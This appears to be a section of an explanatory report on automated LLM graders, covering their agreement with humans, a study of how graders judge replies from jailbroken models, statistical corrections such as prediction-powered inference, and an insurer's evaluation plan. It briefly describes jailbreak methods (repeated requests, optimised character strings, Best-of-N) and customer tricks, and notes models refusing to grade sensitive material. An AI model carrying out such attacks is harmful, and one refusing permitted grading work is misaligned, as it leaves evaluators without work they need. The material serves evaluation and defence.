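| Whether a chat message is toxic | 0.49 | – |
| Medical safety | 0.01 | – |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o judged summaries about as well as a single human rater. It did no better than chance when judging medical safety, and worse than chance when judging the safety of conversations. Its average over all tasks, 0.28, would therefore mislead both a newspaper that uses it to check summaries and a clinic that uses it to check advice.

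Some of the poor safety results have causes other than bad judgement. Many models refused to judge sensitive material or gave explanations instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced each unusable answer with a random one, which pulls kappa towards zero. Testers still can't use a model that refuses to grade. People also hardly agreed with one another on the conversations.

On items scored along a scale, all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, as models do, while experts apply stricter criteria. They call this speculative, and the experts and non-experts mostly judged different datasets, so differences between the tasks could explain the gap. All the models also agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is a problem for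 using them to grade machine-written replies.

The models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, though the counselling study found large gaps with models from 2026. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had models take the Polish exam for adjudicators of public procurement disputes. The automated grades for the written judgments often differed from the official committee's. Karp and colleagues add that being correct on average is not enough in law.

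### Grading the replies of attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines the hardest case for a grader. It covers attacks on four open models (Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B) using 100 harmful requests and five methods, which range from sending the plain request repeatedly to a software search for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

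An automated grader called StrongREJECT first picked out the replies that it considered harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. By that standard only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper gives these counts but attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.)

The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the replies, chosen so that half the replies for every combination of model and attack were harmful. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. On replies to plain requests, the grader from the HarmBench benchmark was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the kind of harm. Average accuracy across all graders and requests was only slightly above 50%.

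A badly chosen threshold could produce such results, for example if a grader ranked replies correctly but flagged too many of them. To check this, the researchers calculated how often a harmful reply gets a higher score than a harmless one. For the grader JailJudge and Llama 3.1 8B, this ranged from 48% to 64% across the attacks, where 50% is chance, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

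These figures cover only the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so they do not show how often the graders are right across all replies. The researchers left out everything StrongREJECT had passed, including the many obvious refusals, and other graders are likely to misjudge the same replies as StrongREJECT. Suppose an attack produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 doubtful replies, of which 50 are harmful. A grader that passes every refusal and flags every doubtful reply is right about 95% of all the replies but only 50% of the doubtful ones.

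Even so, that grader would report an attack success rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%. The doubtful replies decide the result of an attack test, so it is reasonable to judge graders on them. A more important limit is that the study tested specialised open models, one of them built on Llama 2, so its results are weak evidence of how well a leading model of 2026 would grade. The labels also measure whether a model tried to comply, so useless instructions for a crime could count as harmful, and a grader with a stricter definition would be marked wrong for calling them harmless.

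Grading errors favour attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. To correct for false successes, the researchers multiplied the reported success rate by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate among the attacks to the lowest.

That correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the harmful replies that the grader passed. The researchers also propose a reduced benchmark of the 41 requests that graders judge most accurately, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. That figure is probably too optimistic, since they calculated it on the same data they used to choose the requests. The reduced benchmark also doesn't measure how a model handles the difficult requests it leaves out.

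### Correcting the machine's failure rate

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects errors in both directions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to automated graders. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the formula is

corrected failure rate = machine's failure rate on all replies + average of (expert verdict − machine verdict) on the labelled replies

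Suppose a grader marks 10,000 of the insurer's replies and fails 8% of them. Handlers then label a random sample of 200 without seeing the machine's grades.

| | Machine fails | Machine passes |
|---|---|---|
| Handler fails | 14 | 8 |
| Handler passes | 2 | 176 |

The handlers failed 8 replies (4%) that the machine had passed, and passed 2 (1%) that it had failed. The average difference is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 8 + 3 = 11%.

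The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + s²/m )

where *p* is the machine's failure rate, *n* the number of machine grades, *s²* the variance of the difference between handler and machine, and *m* the number of labelled replies. The difference is 1 for 4% of the replies, −1 for 1% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.0000074 + 0.0002455), or 3.1 points.

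| Method | Failure rate (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine grades, uncorrected | 8 | 0.5 |
| 200 expert labels alone | 11 | 4.3 |
| Both together | 11 | 3.1 |

The uncorrected estimate is wrong even though it has by far the smallest margin of error, because that margin accounts only for chance and not for the grader's errors. Without the grader, the handlers would have to label about 390 replies to reduce the margin to 3.1 points. The grader therefore saves them from labelling about 190 replies, which would take about 16 hours at five minutes each.

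Grading more replies by machine would hardly reduce the margin of error, since almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels. With a million machine grades the margin would still be 3.1 points, but with 800 expert labels it would be 1.6.

A poor grader can make the estimate worse than having none. If the grader wrongly passed 9% of replies and wrongly failed 6%, the corrected rate would still be 11%, but the margin would grow to 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe a tuned version that prevents this by giving the machine less weight:

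corrected failure rate = experts' failure rate on the sample + λ × (machine's failure rate on all replies − its failure rate on the sample)

Setting λ (lambda) to 0 removes the machine's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the same formula as before. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts agree. It is about 0.15 with the poor grader, which brings the margin back to 4.3 points. It is about 0.8 with the good one, which shrinks the margin only from 3.1 to 3.0.

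An older method from medical testing corrects the grader's results using its error rates. In the sample, the grader caught 14 of 22 true failures and passed 176 of 178 good replies. Correcting for these rates also gives 11%, but with a margin of about 4.3 points, which is no better than using the labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the simple version of prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this method.

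### When the correction is valid

The labelled replies must be a random sample of the replies the estimate covers. If the handlers label only the easy or suspicious-looking cases, the average difference no longer applies to the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method for AI evaluation assume that the tester does not choose new cases based on earlier verdicts. Newer versions allow this but need different formulas.

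A robustness test needs a separate sample of expert labels for each condition. Suppose the figures above are for mistyped questions. For plain questions, suppose the machine fails 5% of replies, and experts label 200 more replies and find that it wrongly passed 2% and wrongly failed 1%. The corrected failure rate for plain questions is then 6%.

| | Plain questions (%) | Mistyped questions (%) | Increase (points) |
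|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Corrected with labels from plain questions only | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with labels from each condition | 6 | 11 | 5 |

An insurer that labelled only the replies to plain questions would still underestimate the harm from typing errors. With labels from both conditions, the estimated increase is 5 points, plus or minus about 4. To estimate it to within 2 points, the insurer would need roughly 800 labels per condition.

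A new model or a new attack needs new expert labels because the grader's accuracy can change. The HarmBench grader's accuracy differed by 13 points between two models given the same plain requests, so a correction based on one model's labels could be badly wrong for the other.

The labels also have to come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of automated graders for code, experts scored only 15 of the 54 test cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another. Correcting with such labels would add the labelling model's errors to the result. Experts make errors too, so the corrected rate estimates how these experts would have judged all 10,000 replies, which may differ from the truth.

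The formula can understate the uncertainty when failures are rare. If the handlers and the machine agreed on all 200 replies, *s²* would be zero and the formula would give a margin of 0.5 points. But the machine could still be wrongly passing up to about 1.5% of all replies, ones that a handler would fail. To find failures that rare, the insurer needs a larger sample or a different way of finding cases.

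### Sending disagreements to experts

One way to find faulty replies is to grade everything twice and have experts read the replies on which the two grades differ. Grina and Kalashnikova (2025), in *Évaluation de la Robustesse des LLM*, propose this for a model that extracts facts such as the client and the selection criteria from calls for tenders. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 5, and a script separately measures how well the extracted facts match the answer key.
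2. Software converts both scores to a scale from 0 to 1.
3. If they differ by more than 0.2, at least two experts score the answer independently. They discuss any major disagreement, if necessary with a third expert. Their score replaces the automatic ones.
4. If the scores differ by 0.2 or less, the final score is the average of the two.

The threshold is strict because one grade on the five-point scale is worth 0.25, so a difference of a single grade is enough to involve the experts. The experts see both automatic scores, which could influence them, so hiding the scores until they have decided would be safer. Grina and Kalashnikova have published the design but no results yet, so it is unknown how many answers would need an expert.

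The fourth step is the weak point because nobody reads the answers on which both methods agree. Suppose two methods grade 10,000 of the insurer's replies. They disagree on 600, and the handlers read all 600 and find 300 failures. The methods agree on the other 9,400 and fail 470 of them. The insurer would report 770 failures, or 7.7%.

Suppose the handlers also read a random 200 of the 9,400 replies and find six failures that both graders had passed, and no false alarms. Six in 200 is 3%, which suggests about 282 missed failures among the 9,400 and raises the estimate to 1,052 failures, or 10.5%. More than a quarter of those failures are in a group of replies that the handlers would otherwise have skipped.

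Such shared errors are common in attack tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of request on which the four graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, so a majority vote would not correct their errors. It also measured how accurately each grader judged replies that the other three had all misjudged. If the graders' errors were independent, each would be about as accurate on these replies as on any others. Instead, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on these replies.

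A language model and a script, the pair Grina and Kalashnikova propose, probably share fewer errors than two similar language models because they differ more from each other. Many testers don't use a second grader. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automated graders in multilingual work or for less common languages, and lists only one that combined the verdicts of several graders.

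Reading the disagreements is still a faster way for handlers to find examples of bad advice. In the example, half of the 600 disputed replies were failures, compared with about a tenth of all replies. To estimate the failure rate, handlers also need the 200 random replies, and they need to keep the two sets of labels separate, because a simple average over all 800 would greatly overestimate how often the model fails.

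### Who checks what at the insurer

Suppose the insurer plans to let its model label every incoming message, pass the urgent ones to a handler and answer the routine ones without staff checking the replies. Before launch, it tests 2,000 messages in three conditions: as customers wrote them, with typing errors and pasted emails added, and with tricks customers might use to get faster service or a payment. That produces 6,000 labels and 6,000 draft replies.

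| Question | Method | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label "urgent" or "routine", and does it match the answer key? | Rule | All 6,000 |
| Do policy numbers, amounts and telephone numbers match the insurer's records? | Rule | All 6,000 |
| Does the reply answer the question and include each point on the handlers' checklist? | Two automated graders | All 6,000 |
| How often are the graders wrong? | Handlers | 200 random replies per condition |
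| Which grader is right when they disagree? | Handlers | About 300, if they disagree on 5% |
| Is the advice safe when the message mentions gas, electricity or an injury? | Handlers | About 240, if 4% of messages do |

Grading starts with rules because they take little compute and make no errors of judgement. The routing software accepts only two words as labels, so a rule can grade the label by comparing it with the answer key, without a language model. This comparison will catch a trick that gets a scratched door handle labelled "urgent". A rule would be too rigid to grade the advice itself.

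The insurer asks the automated graders specific questions, such as whether the reply tells the customer to keep away from the light, rather than asking them to rate its overall quality. Before using the graders, the insurer tests them on the deliberately damaged and restyled replies described above. If a grader finds that a customer has tricked the model into promising a payment, a handler must confirm it before the insurer counts it as a successful attack.

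The handlers read every reply about gas, electricity or injuries because a single error there could do more harm than all the others together, and because the graders are least reliable on safety. A simple word search will miss some of these messages, such as one that mentions only a smell of rotten eggs, so the handlers still need the random samples for these topics too.

The handlers read at most 1,140 replies in total. With two handlers each spending five minutes on every reply, this takes up to 190 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 6,000. The insurer uses only the 600 random replies to calculate a corrected failure rate for each condition, then compares the unfavourable end of that rate's margin of error with the pass mark.

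When the insurer installs a new version of the model, it can rerun the rules and graders with little effort, but the handlers have to label three new random samples, which takes two of them 100 hours in total. After the launch, they should also label a random sample of sent replies each month, because customers will start writing about things the test didn't cover.
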